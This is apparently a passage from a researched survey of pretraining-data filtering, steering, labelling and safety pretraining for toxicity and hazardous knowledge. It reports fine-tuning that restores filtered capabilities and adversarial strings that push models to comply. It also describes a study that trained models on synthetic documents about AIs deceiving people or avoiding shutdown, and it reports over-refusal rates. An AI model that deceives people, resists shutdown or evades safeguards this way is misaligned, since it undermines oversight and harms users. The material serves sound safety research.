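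They trained each model only once because pretraining is expensive, so some of the smaller differences may be chance. For example, the model trained on unfiltered C4 scored 91.2 on Social Bias Frames in the toxicity experiments and 93.1 in the quality experiments, a gap almost as large as the inverse filter's gain on the same set. But the unfiltered model's averages over all four sets are nearly identical, so the inverse filter's average gain is more believable than its gain on any one set. The drop on DynaHate is too large to dismiss as noise.

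The models are also tiny by the standards of 2026, and nobody has repeated the experiment at the scale of current chatbots. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri and Duchi (2026) found that, with enough computing power, no existing filter is likely to beat training on unfiltered Common Crawl, and that large models benefit even from nominally low-quality text. They studied filtering for quality rather than toxicity, but if large models can learn something useful from almost any document, removing documents may harm them more than it harms small models.

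### Whose text the filters remove

Filtering makes a model worse at predicting text about some groups than others. Welbl and colleagues compared their filtered and unfiltered models on Wikipedia sentences about actors and about people of different ethnic backgrounds. The unfiltered model predicted text about women and men almost equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412, but the filtered model did worse on text about women. The unfiltered model was better at predicting text about Hispanic Americans than text about European Americans, but filtering did the most damage to predictions of text about Hispanic Americans.

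Filtering also widened a gap between dialects. Even the unfiltered model found tweets in African-American English harder to predict (a loss of 5.53) than tweets in English closer to that of white Americans (4.77). African-American English makes up only about 0.07% of C4's documents, so a filter that misclassifies the dialect as hostile removes text that is already scarce.

Filtering did reduce toxicity for both dialects. When prompted with tweets, the unfiltered model wrote continuations that human raters gave an average toxicity of 0.11 for African-American English and 0.10 for the other tweets. With the strictest filter, these averages fell to 0.02 and 0.04. Speakers of African-American English would therefore meet less abuse from the filtered model, but it would also understand them less well.

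The cause seems to be the labels that classifiers learn from. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak et al., 2021) points out that many annotators do not know African-American English and misjudge it as toxic. Much real abuse also targets minorities, so words such as "gay" and "Muslim" appear more often in toxic comments than elsewhere, and classifiers learn to treat the words themselves as signs of toxicity.

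Xu and colleagues made an already trained GPT-2 less toxic, rather than filtering its pretraining data. They used four methods, which included fine-tuning it on harmless comments and steering it away from text that a classifier rated as toxic. All four relied on the same kind of labels. One steering method raised perplexity 2.1-fold on harmless tweets in white-aligned English and 4.3-fold on harmless tweets that mentioned minorities. GPT-2's perplexity was originally about three times as high on African-American English as on white-aligned English, and another steering method raised that ratio to almost 400 at its strongest settings. The detoxified models also tended to change the subject when given the first half of a tweet in African-American English.

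### A 2026 audit of filters

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) audited four filters that developers have used on real training data, by running them over Common Crawl sentences that mention people's gender or region of origin. The filters were a list of slurs, a list of sexual terms and two classifiers. The audit also tested three guardrails, which are models that check a chatbot's inputs and outputs for harmful content.

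The list of sexual terms flagged 76.8% of the sentences about transgender people and 48.5% of those about cisgender people. It flagged 61.4% of the sentences about women and 47.3% of those about men. The guardrails showed the same pattern. Qwen3Guard, for example, flagged 68.3% of the sentences about transgender people and 43.6% of those about cisgender people.

The researchers calculated these numbers only for sentences that at least one filter had already flagged. When a sentence about a transgender person is flagged, the sexual word list is usually one of the filters that flagged it, but this does not mean that a developer would delete three-quarters of all text about transgender people. The slur list flagged slightly fewer of the transgender sentences (3.5%) than of the cisgender ones (5.7%). Among these filters, the over-flagging therefore comes mostly from one crude list, and a developer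 could fix that fairly easily by replacing the list.

Two linguistics students then read 500 of the sentences and decided whether they would remove each one. They would have kept 88.5% of those the filters flagged. They kept some sentences because they contained practical information, political opinion or, in 16 cases, first-person testimony. The true rate of false alarms may well be lower, because the sample deliberately included many sentences on which the systems disagreed, and two readers cannot represent the public. The filters also missed some harmful sentences. Of about 257,000 that no filter flagged, the guardrail MD-Judge marked 2,948 as toxic or as demeaning to a group.

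False alarms of this kind are a fairness problem, and they probably also make a model worse at recognising abuse, because they remove testimony about abuse and articles that condemn it from the training data.

### Why hazardous knowledge is different

Filtering has a better record against dangerous technical knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models of 6.9 billion parameters after removing text related to biological weapons. They flagged documents that contained at least two terms from a technical list. The stricter version of the filter removed all flagged documents, about 8% of the pretraining documents. In the last part of training, the milder version used a classifier to restore the harmless ones. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

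The filtered models did no better than chance on biology questions that required them to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives. Their general knowledge did not suffer. They remained resistant to learning the kind of text that had been removed, even after O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned them on about 300 million tokens of it over 10,000 steps. Earlier safeguards, which developers add in post-training, usually fail within a few hundred steps.

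Developers want a language model to produce harmful speech less often but still recognize it, and filtering the training data cannot remove one ability without harming the other. Biological weapons are different, because developers want the model to be ignorant of them.

Making a pathogen more dangerous takes specific facts from a limited set of scientific documents, whereas an insult takes ordinary words and a hostile attitude, both of which a model can learn from novels, court reports and arguments about football. The International AI Safety Report 2026 similarly finds that data filtering limits broad domains of knowledge better than narrow behaviours.

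Even with biology, filtering does not help when the prompt supplies the missing information. When O'Brien and colleagues gave a filtered model a scientific abstract that contained the answer, the model could use it. This happens all the time with harmful speech, because a hostile prompt already contains the tone, the target and often the vocabulary. That may be why Welbl and colleagues' most heavily filtered model still produced toxic text after 41% of toxic prompts.

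It is also unsettled whether the effects of filtering last. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data of models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. Filtering made the models worse at viral proteins, and the effect grew with model size up to 3 billion parameters. But fine-tuning restored the lost performance, and the computing time cost about $80 even for the largest model. An attacker would need relevant data to do the same for harmful speech, but anyone can collect hateful posts from the web.

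More precise filters might reduce this loss. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical knowledge from language models by filtering individual tokens instead of whole documents. This reduced medical ability as much as document filtering did, with less harm to other abilities. In their largest models, token filtering meant that learning medicine took about 7,000 times as much computing power. They could still train the filtered models to behave properly on medical topics, which suggests that a model does not need detailed knowledge of a subject to learn good conduct around it. It is uncertain whether this holds for hate speech, because a model has to recognise an insult before it can respond well to one. But a token filter could at least remove a slur from a news article and keep the article's explanation.

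### What developers filter

Toxicity filters have been uncommon. Longpre and colleagues listed 17 well-known models with training data from 2018 to 2022. All had a quality filter, but only T5, LaMDA, Chinchilla and BLOOM had a toxicity filter. T5 used a word list. Chinchilla used Google's SafeSearch, which mainly detects pornography, and BLOOM's filter also targeted pornography.

By 2025, several leading developers, including OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, had said publicly that they filtered harmful content from pretraining data. O'Brien and colleagues complained that none of them explained precisely what they removed, how much they removed, or how they judged the results. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether these filters target hate speech, weapons or something else.

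Beam is an open-weight model from Reflection AI with 501 billion parameters, trained on 23.8 trillion tokens. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes in detail how the training data was cleaned for quality, but it covers safety filtering in one paragraph. Reflection AI removed duplicates, personal data and "not safe for work" content, a label that usually means pornography and sometimes gore. That paragraph does not mention a filter for hate speech or threats, or state how much text was removed.

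Reflection AI's priorities fit the advice of Longpre and colleagues, though one company's report cannot represent the whole industry. The company put most of its safety work into post-training, where it taught Beam to refuse harmful requests without also refusing harmless ones that look suspicious. In the company's own tests, Beam refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests and answered 81.5% of harmless ones. For future models, Reflection AI plans to use pretraining filters tailored to individual harms.

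## Is a model that has read toxic text easier to make civil?

Longpre and colleagues advise developers to preserve a model's ability to recognize toxic text when pretraining it, assuming that developers can reduce its toxic output afterwards. They did not test whether that later step works better on models that have read more toxic text.

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Kenneth Li and three colleagues at Harvard University added posts from the forum 4chan to a small model's training data, which made the model more toxic. After steering or preference training, however, it was less toxic than a model given the same treatment but no 4chan posts.

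### Why a rare concept might be hard to change

A model's activations for a token are a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per number. Many concepts, which researchers call features, seem to correspond to directions in this space. If toxicity has a direction, the activations for a hateful sentence lie further along it than those for a recipe.

A model has to represent far more features than it has dimensions, so the features' directions cannot all be at right angles. Researchers call this superposition. Changing one feature can therefore disturb others whose directions are similar.

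Li and colleagues measure how crowded a feature is by its entanglement, the largest absolute cosine between its direction and that of any other feature:

E(i) = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, over all j ≠ i

Each v is a direction with length 1, so the dot product of two of them is the cosine of the angle between them. Entanglement is 0 for a feature at right angles to all the others and 1 for a feature that lies on the same line as another. The formula uses the absolute value because opposite directions are also a problem, since moving away from one feature means moving towards the other.

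If three features lie in a plane with their lines 60° apart, each has an entanglement of 0.5. If two of the lines are only 20° apart and the third is at 80° to both, the first two features each have an entanglement of 0.94 and the third has 0.17. A researcher could then change the third feature with little effect on the first two, but could hardly change either of those without changing the other.

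For N features in M dimensions, the highest entanglement of any feature is at least

√((N − M) / ((N − 1)M))

The researchers trained a toy network with four dimensions on text from three artificial sources. Each source cycled through the same four symbols according to its own rule and could produce four distinct sequences. Counting each sequence as a feature gives N = 12 features in M = 4 dimensions, so the bound is √(8/44), or about 0.43. At least one feature must be that entangled, however the network arranges its directions.

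The researchers made one source rarer than the others and varied how much text it contributed. Features from the common sources had an average entanglement of around 0.8. The rare source's features were more entangled than the rest when it contributed little text, but their entanglement dropped sharply towards the average as its contribution grew.

Li and colleagues suspected that when filtering makes toxic examples rare in the training data, a model may represent toxicity along a direction that it also uses for unrelated, more common concepts. Suppressing toxicity would then damage the model's other abilities. Adding toxic examples to the training data might help separate toxicity from those concepts.

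### Adding 4chan to the training data

To test this in a language model, the researchers trained versions of OLMo 1B on C4, a filtered collection of web text, with varying amounts of text from 4chan's "Politically Incorrect" board. They kept the C4 text constant at about 20 billion tokens and raised the share of 4chan text from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points, training two models for each mixture. They treated C4 as clean, but it contains some toxic text, so the experiment compares training on a little toxic text with training on a lot.

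The 4chan posts did not make the models less capable in general. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, models trained on equal numbers of tokens scored 31.2% with no 4chan data, 32.8% with 20% 4chan data and 31.4% with 25%. These scores are not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

The researchers then used linear probes to test how clearly the models represented toxicity. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results, and classifies the text as toxic if the total exceeds a threshold. Training finds the weights that best separate toxic from non-toxic labelled examples, and those weights also define a direction in the space of activations. If the probe works well on new examples, the activations contain information about toxicity in a simple form, but this does not prove that the model uses it.

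The researchers fitted a separate probe to each attention head, a component that carries information between tokens. They trained the probes on ToxiGen statements that people had rated and tested them on held-out statements. Average probe accuracy was only about one percentage point higher for the model trained with 25% 4chan than for the one trained on C4 alone (95% confidence interval 0.67 to 1.18). The number of heads with highly accurate probes also grew, which may matter more because the steering method changes only the heads with the most accurate probes.

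In another test, the researchers found the 50 tokens closest to each model's toxicity direction. They counted about 6 as toxic for the C4 model and 11 for the 4chan model. The 4chan model's list includes "stupid", "worst" and "mock", but also "Jew" and "Jews", while the C4 model's list includes "Gay". Both directions therefore seem to partly reflect who gets insulted, a mistake that toxicity classifiers also make.

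### Steering the models away from toxicity

Steering changes a model's activations while it writes and leaves its parameters alone. In its simplest form, a researcher takes a direction v that stands for toxicity and subtracts a multiple of it from the activations a:

a′ = a − αv

The number α sets how much toxicity is subtracted, and the side effects depend on how entangled toxicity is with other features. If another feature's direction has a cosine of 0.8 with v, subtracting 10 units of toxicity also removes 8 units of that feature, compared with 1 unit if the cosine is 0.1.

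Li and colleagues steered 30 attention heads at three strengths. They also tried a prompt that asked the model to be respectful and unbiased. Each version of the model continued 3,000 prompts from ToxiGen and 3,000 from RealToxicityPrompts, and Perspective API scored the continuations, shown here on a scale from 0 to 100. To check how much the treatment damaged the model, they measured its loss on ordinary web text, where lower is better.

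| Training data and treatment | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 only, untreated | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| C4 only, prompt | 32.1 | 31.0 | 2.62 |
| C4 only, weak steering | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| C4 only, medium steering | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| C4 only, strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| With 10% 4chan, untreated | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| With 10% 4chan, prompt | 29.1 | 24.8 | 2.62 |
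| With 10% 4chan, weak steering | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| With 10% 4chan, medium steering | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| With 10% 4chan, strong steering | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the 4chan model was clearly more toxic than the C4 model, but at every steering strength it was less toxic on both sets of prompts. Comparing the models at the same strength setting is not enough, however, because stronger steering can always reduce toxicity by making the writing worse. Strong steering raised the 4chan model's loss by 0.61, which multiplies its perplexity by about 1.8.

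A fairer comparison matches the models by loss. Under weak steering, their losses were almost the same, and the 4chan model was less than half as toxic on ToxiGen and somewhat less toxic on RealToxicityPrompts. The 4chan model's loss under medium steering (2.85) was close to the C4 model's under strong steering (2.88). At those settings, the 4chan model was much less toxic on ToxiGen (8.2 versus 19.8) but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 versus 13.3). Interpolating between the C4 model's results gives a RealToxicityPrompts score of about 14.7 at a loss of 2.85, so the two models were roughly level on those prompts.

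The method may partly explain the large advantage on ToxiGen. The researchers fitted their probes to ToxiGen statements, and if the steering directions came from the same probes, those directions would suit ToxiGen prompts best. On RealToxicityPrompts, the 4chan data clearly helped only when the steering was weak.

The prompting results do not have this weakness. When asked for respectful text, both models had a loss of 2.62. The request barely changed the C4 model's toxicity score on RealToxicityPrompts but cut the 4chan model's from 46.1 to 24.8.

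### Fine-tuning and preference training

Few developers rely on steering, so the results for ordinary post-training probably matter more. Li and colleagues fine-tuned the models on example answers, and separately used direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method of training on comparisons between answers. Here are the toxicity scores for different shares of 4chan in the training data.

| Share of 4chan | Fine-tuning, ToxiGen | Fine-tuning, RealToxicityPrompts | DPO, ToxiGen | DPO, RealToxicityPrompts |
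|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 39.3 | 28.0 | 38.9 | 29.7 |
| 5% | 38.4 | 26.2 | 33.9 | 19.9 |
| 10% | 37.6 | 25.8 | 27.5 | 13.0 |
| 15% | 37.5 | 25.8 | 26.9 | 13.2 |
| 20% | 38.2 | 26.4 | 29.3 | 16.0 |

After fine-tuning, the models trained on 4chan data were about as toxic as those trained without it, even though they had started out more toxic. After DPO, toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts was less than half as high with 10% 4chan data as with none, and the loss was nearly the same, at 2.73 and 2.71. This is the study's best evidence that toxic pretraining data can help, because DPO is a standard method, the effect appears on both sets of prompts, and language quality drops very little.

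It does not show that DPO removes toxicity from the model. Other experiments suggest that preference training mostly bypasses it.

### How far the result goes

Steered models became less toxic as the share of 4chan text rose to 10%. Above that share they became more toxic again, though still less toxic than the C4 model. Li and colleagues do not recommend 10% as a general rule, and they included 25% only to make sure they went past the best value. The ideal share for another model could be quite different, especially if its ordinary web text already contains more abuse than C4.

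The 4chan models also trained on up to 5.6 billion extra tokens, and no model in the toxicity comparison received an equal amount of extra harmless text. More text of any kind seems unlikely to halve toxicity after DPO by itself, but it could account for some of the gain. All the toxic text came from one forum with its own slang and usual targets. The models were also very small, and Reflection AI trained Beam on more than a thousand times as many tokens.

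The proposed explanation is less certain than the results. The researchers measured entanglement only in the toy network, since nobody knows how to count all the features in a real language model. Steering also damaged the 4chan model's writing more than the C4 model's, although a less entangled toxicity direction should lead to less damage. Medium steering raised the 4chan model's loss by 0.23 and the C4 model's by 0.12, and strong steering raised them by 0.61 and 0.28. The same setting may push one model further than another, so this does not refute the explanation, but the gain in control could have some other cause.

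Other studies support parts of the explanation. Merullo and colleagues found frequency thresholds for facts, which fit the explanation, and suggest that developers could adjust training data to reach such thresholds. *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?* (2025) examined saved versions of two open models with about 7 billion parameters. Steering started to work for a concept as the model's activations became easier to separate linearly. Some of the concepts were emotions, for which there is no correct answer, so judging when steering worked partly required interpretation.

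*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) tested 24 families of concepts and found that steering worked better for those that were more linearly accessible in a form aligned with the model's output, with correlations from 0.72 to 0.87. Ordinary steering had no effect on concepts that were present but encoded in a more complicated way. So ordinary steering can fail to reduce toxicity even when a model contains information about it.

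A model may not need much toxic text to form a usable direction, though. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) found that directions for character traits such as "evil" formed in OLMo-3-7B within the first 0.22% of pretraining. These early directions could still steer the finished assistant, although they kept changing in the meantime. Evil is a broader concept than toxicity, but the result suggests that extra toxic data would refine an existing direction rather than create one.

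### Refusing questions about a missing subject

If a model needs to know harmful material to handle it well, removing a subject from pretraining should make it harder to train the model to refuse questions about that subject. Rathi and Radford found that the effect depends on how developers remove the subject. They removed medical text from the training data, then taught 1.8-billion-parameter models to refuse medical questions from the public and to answer ordinary requests.

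A model trained with every medical token replaced by a placeholder refused new medical questions twice as often as a model trained on unfiltered data, but did not refuse noticeably more ordinary requests. A model trained with the medical tokens visible but excluded from the loss refused medical questions slightly less often than the model trained on unfiltered data. Removing whole documents worked badly because the resulting model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

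Rathi and Radford argue that this is compatible with the findings on toxicity. A filtered model may be able to refuse medical questions just by detecting tokens it never trained on. Toxic text rarely contains such tokens, because most of its words are ordinary. Slurs are probably the nearest equivalent to medical terms, and a model could perhaps learn to refuse them in the same way.

Their probes point to a drawback of this approach. The filtered models could tell medical tokens from others almost as well as the unfiltered model, and the gap shrank as the models grew. But the filtered models struggled to tell neurology from infectious disease. Rathi and Radford conclude that filtering prevents fine-grained control over parts of the filtered subject. This would be a serious loss for harmful speech, because a moderator needs a model that can tell a threat from a news report about one. It may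 be acceptable for dangerous science, where a developer can have the model refuse everything on the subject.

### Similar experiments with other harmful text

Nobody appears to have repeated the 4chan experiment with a larger model. The closest attempt is *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026), which used examples of bad AI behavior rather than toxic text. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on data that included about 1% synthetic documents about AI systems that, for instance, deceive people or avoid shutdown. They trained other models on data with the ordinary amount of text about AI, with most of that text removed, or with extra documents about AI systems that behave well.

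All the models then went through the same fine-tuning and DPO. The researchers gave them scenarios with two possible actions and counted how often the models chose the bad one.

| Text about AI in the training data | Bad choices before post-training | Bad choices after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 44.7% | 34.9% |
| Mostly removed | 30.9% | 30.8% |
| Extra bad examples throughout | 50.8% | 26.9% |
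| Extra bad examples in the last 9% only | 67.2% | 44.6% |
| Extra bad examples in a short final stage | 73.5% | 45.7% |
| Extra good examples throughout | 9.2% | 13.2% |

The model with bad examples throughout behaved worse than both the ordinary and the filtered model before post-training, and better than both afterwards. The 4chan experiment found the same reversal, and Tice and colleagues suggest that the explanation may be the same. However, they trained only one model of each kind, the advantage over the filtered model is just four percentage points, and good examples helped much more than bad ones.

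Late exposure to bad examples had the opposite effect, leaving the models worse than the ordinary one even after post-training. They had seen only about a tenth as many bad documents as the model exposed throughout training, so the number of documents cannot explain the harm. Perhaps a model needs time to learn other things after it learns about bad behaviour, or perhaps whatever it learns last has the most influence.

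In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) also varied the timing, using models with 1.7 billion parameters. Their harmful text came with warnings, labels or refusals, so the study tests more than exposure to such text. The base model trained only on safe text complied with harmful requests most often, which fits the idea that ignorance is a poor safeguard. But that model had also seen no examples of refusals, which alone could explain its behaviour.

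Their probes separated safe from harmful text most clearly when the model had been trained on the labelled harmful text from the start. Under ordinary sampling, though, the safest base models were those first trained on it after 20% or 60% of pretraining. Early exposure worked best when the researchers generated text with a method that discards drafts the model is likely to label as harmful. A clearer internal representation of harm therefore seems to help most when something in the system uses it, as steering does.

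Exposure can also affect how well good behaviour survives later training. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) continued pretraining a partly trained 1-billion-parameter model on a final 500 million tokens of harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers and critiques of them. After fine-tuning, it refused harmful requests no more often than a model given ordinary web text instead. Both models were then trained with DPO on general preference data, which tends to reduce refusals. The refusal rate fell by 24.0 percentage points in the model that had read the harmful scenarios and by 32.2 points in the other.

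Late exposure helped in this case, and most of the protection disappeared when Lu and colleagues put ordinary web text after the harmful scenarios. The result differs from that for the bad-AI documents probably because the scenario texts include criticism of their unsafe answers. The effect also almost disappeared when the scenarios made up only about 0.01% of the preceding training data. The model that kept more of its refusals also refused more harmless requests, and a separate classifier found little or no difference in how harmful the two models' answers were.

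## Does it matter how harmful text is framed in training?

The 4chan posts in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* were not marked as hateful, while the harmful scenarios that Lu, Tang and Cavallaro used came with criticism. Developers can attach a judgement to any harmful text before training a model on it. If this works, a model could learn to recognise abuse with less risk of learning to write it.

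A developer might treat the invented sentence "Those people ruin every street they move into" in any of these ways.

| Treatment | What the model reads in pretraining |
|---|---|
| None | The sentence as it stands |
| Label | "This is a toxic post", then the sentence |
| Rewriting | A lesson about residents who blamed newcomers for the state of their street, and why that was unfair |
| Refusal | A request for a leaflet against the newcomers, which an assistant declines with reasons |
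| Verdict | The sentence, then "Unsafe" |

### Early experiments with labels

Two groups tried labeling training text in 2023, on models that are tiny by today's standards. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) used a classifier to score the toxicity of every sentence in 3.32 billion tokens of the Pile. They put a "good" marker before sentences that scored below a toxicity threshold and a "bad" marker before the rest, then trained a model with 124 million parameters on the result. To generate text, they prompted the model with the "good" marker. This method is called conditional training because the model learns the probability of a text given its label.

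An ordinary model learns a mixture of the two kinds of text:

p(x) = p(good) · p(x | good) + p(bad) · p(x | bad)

Suppose that 4% of the sentences with a certain opening are bad, and that a particular insult comes next in half of the bad ones and in one in a thousand of the good ones. An ordinary model would give the insult a probability of about 2.1%. A model trained on sentences labeled "good" or "bad" would give it 0.1% after the "good" marker and 50% after the "bad" one. The second model has learned the insult just as well, but the developer can control how likely the model is to produce it by choosing the marker.

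The switch reduced toxicity. Without a prompt, the labelled model's text had an average toxicity score of 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 for the ordinary model's. The labelled model did about as well as the ordinary one on general language tests. Adding the labels only for the last half or the last tenth of training worked less well. Korbak and colleagues also had another language model write prompts designed to draw out offensive replies. The labelled model's replies were up to ten times less toxic than the ordinary model's, but they kept getting more toxic over ten rounds of attack.

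Filtering came second to labelling on toxicity, but not by a wide margin. The same classifier labelled the training text and graded the output, which is the circularity Hartmann and colleagues warn about. None of the tests measured whether the model had become better at recognising toxic text.

In *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of labelling toxicity in training text. They put a sentence such as "This is a non-toxic post" before many of the passages that Perspective API scored as most or least toxic, and left about 65% of the training text unlabelled. Across models with 357 million and 1.3 billion parameters, putting the non-toxic label before a prompt cut the toxicity probability by 61% on average, compared with 17% for filtering the training data. Most of the benefit disappeared when the prompt didn't include the label.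 In a small model, labelling passages with one of two fixed values reduced toxicity probability by 36%, while labelling them with their exact toxicity scores reduced it by only 7%.

Labels improved the recognition of offensive text by 1.3%, while filtering improved it by 2.5%. This counts against the idea that a model needs toxic text to recognise toxicity. The filter replaced about 4% of the passages with harmless ones, so the model trained on as much text as before. When the researchers instead removed whole toxic documents without replacing them, a small model's recognition fell by 8%. Some of the loss that other studies attribute to missing toxic text may therefore come from training on less text. At 8.3 billion parameters, labels helped slightly more than filtering, improving recognition by 12.7% compared with 11.5%.

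Prabhumoye and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who controls the prompt can use the toxic label to make the model write toxic text. Still, Korbak and colleagues note that Google's PaLM 2 got good results on toxicity with labels on only a fraction of its training data. Inoculation prompting later applied a similar idea to fine-tuning.

### Rewriting, refusals and lessons

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) went further and changed the harmful text itself. They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters, mostly on educational web pages, and scored the documents for harm from 0 to 5. Mild swearing scores 1, minor personal insults 2, stereotypes and insults to social groups without aggressive intent 3, slurs and extremist beliefs 4, and hate speech and threats of violence 5. The scale also covers sex, crime and dangerous advice. They used the higher of two classifiers'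 scores for each document, which catches more harmful text but also flags more harmless text.

The researchers then used Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta, to produce three kinds of training text:

- Rewritten documents, from those with scores of 1 to 3. The model turned them into podcasts, textbook chapters, talks and conversations for schoolchildren. Its instructions were to keep the ideas, explain why they were sensitive, and make every sentence safe to read on its own.
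- Refusals, from documents with scores of 4 and 5. The model wrote dialogues in which someone asks for something harmful and an assistant politely declines, gives a reason and sometimes suggests an alternative.
- Moral education, which consists of the same refusals turned into articles about the ethical principle involved.

One published example rewrites a web page about a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. The page describes the photograph of the three Black victims, mentions that such postcards were popular souvenirs, and ends by inviting comments. In the rewritten version, a child asks a parent about a picture of people hanging from trees, and the parent explains that lynchings are a painful part of the country's history, connected to racism. The published part of the conversation leaves out the city and the year, and adds the trees. It gives a moral explanation that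 the original page lacked, although the original was a factual caption that attacked no one.

To compare the training data, Maini and colleagues gave every model the same post-training, which included examples of refusals. All of the models then refused nearly every harmful request. Because even harmless fine-tuning can undo safety training, the researchers next fine-tuned the models on school mathematics problems and measured how often they complied with harmful requests from standard sets.

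| Pretraining data | Harmful compliance rate after mathematics |
|---|---|
| Raw text | 38.8% |
| Only documents with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Score-0 documents and rewritten ones | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, with refusals and moral education | 20.0% |
| All of these and a warning tag, with decoding that uses the tag | About 8% |

Training on only the safest documents made the model less safe than training on everything, and each treatment then made it safer. Maini and colleagues describe moral education as producing the largest gain, but by their figures it lowered the rate by 5.1 percentage points, less than refusals (8.5) or rewriting (10.2). The treatments had little effect on general ability, with average scores on nine standard tests staying between 42.7% and 43.5%.

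### A warning tag that guides the model's writing

The last row of the table depends on a special token that means "potentially unsafe content". The researchers inserted copies of it at random positions in harmful passages, equal to 5% of each passage's length, and never in safe ones. A model trained on this text learns to expect the token when the surrounding text is harmful.

Maini and colleagues use the warning tag to filter drafts as the model writes. Ordinary beam search keeps several unfinished drafts, extends each by one token in several ways, and keeps the most probable results. In their version, they also compute the probability that the model would produce the warning tag as the next token after each extended draft. They discard the half of the drafts for which the tag is most likely, then keep the most probable of the remaining drafts.

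Suppose the program keeps two drafts, and the model has produced these four extensions of "The new neighbours are". The numbers are invented.

| Next word | Probability of the word | Probability that the tag follows | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| vermin | 0.30 | 0.60 | Discarded |
| animals | 0.20 | 0.40 | Discarded |
| friendly | 0.15 | 0.01 | Kept |
| Polish | 0.10 | 0.05 | Kept |

Ordinary beam search would have kept "vermin" and "animals". The check uses the model's ability to recognize harmful text to limit how much of it the model produces, without a separate classifier. But it only compares drafts with each other, so if all of them are hateful, it still keeps half.

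The tag worked much better when the model learned it in pretraining. When the researchers introduced it only in fine-tuning, the harmful compliance rate after the mathematics problems was about 30% instead of 8%.

### When to start

Maini and colleagues applied their treatments from the beginning of training. In their timing experiments, Sam and colleagues, an overlapping team, used the same treatments but began them after 0%, 20% or 60% of 600 billion tokens, training the models only on safe documents until then. A fourth model, trained only on safe documents throughout, was the least safe as a base model.

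Under ordinary decoding, the advantage of starting at 20% or 60% lasted through post-training, and after fine-tuning on mathematics the best start was at about 20%. Sam and colleagues suggest that a model may need to learn language and general knowledge first, or it will pick up only shallow rules about safety. The tag-based search still worked best with a start at 0%. It needs a reliable link between the tag and harmful text, and that link has more time to form if training includes the tag from the start.

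Results from an attack complicate this. The researchers used an algorithm to find strings of text that make a model more likely to comply when added to a harmful request. Against these strings, the tag-based search worked much better in the models that had started at 20% or 60% than in the one that had started at 0%. With ordinary decoding, timing made no noticeable difference.

An early start also helped the researchers' probes separate safe from harmful text, mainly because of the tag. Rewriting and refusals without it helped only slightly. The probes used the same kind of safety scores that had determined where the tag went, so their results mostly confirm that the model learned the distinction it was taught.

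An earlier start also means more rewritten text and more refusals, so the experiment does not separate the effect of timing from that of quantity. Sam and colleagues reply that more of this text did not consistently make models safer. That rules out the possibility that more is always safer, but there could still be an ideal quantity, just as there was an ideal share of 4chan posts. A test of timing alone would have to give every model the same amount of this text.

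### Is it the harmful text or the judgement?

Most of the fall from 38.8% to 8% is not evidence that a model becomes safer by learning about harm. Only the first comparison, between a model trained on raw text and one trained on the safest documents, isolates the effect of reading harmful text in its original form. Neither model read rewritten documents, refusals or moral lessons in pretraining, and the one that had read harmful text complied less often, by five percentage points.

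Even this comparison provides little evidence about abuse. The web pages came from a collection selected for educational value, so many of the documents with a score above 0 were probably like the postcard page, which describes something terrible without endorsing it. The classifiers also flagged harmless documents, so the safe-only model didn't train on those either. And the test requests cover harms such as hacking and fraud, so a model could improve on them without getting better at handling hate speech.

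The other steps add judgements from Llama-3.1-8B, a model already trained to behave well, about what to explain, what to soften and how to refuse. A model trained on many of its refusals would probably learn to refuse even if none of them had started from a harmful web page. To test this, researchers could use Llama to generate the same number of refusals from a plain list of topics and add them to the safe documents. If the compliance rate fell just as far, the harmful text would have contributed nothing. A developer who only wants a safe model might not care where the safety comes from, but it matters for the claim that understanding harm is what makes a model safe.

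Rewriting can also reduce toxicity without adding judgement. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) describes a method that finds toxic phrases in training text and rewrites them while keeping the meaning. The method lowered the toxicity probability of GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2, from 0.42 to 0.18.

However, the model that does the rewriting may leave its own traces in the text. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026), a study of social bias in very small language models, used a larger Llama model to rewrite the toxic 3.39% of sentences in the training data. Bias fell surprisingly little, perhaps because the rewritten sentences carried Llama's own style and biases. Deleting the toxic sentences worked better than rewriting them and reduced bias significantly. Deleting the same number of harmless sentences did not have the same effect.

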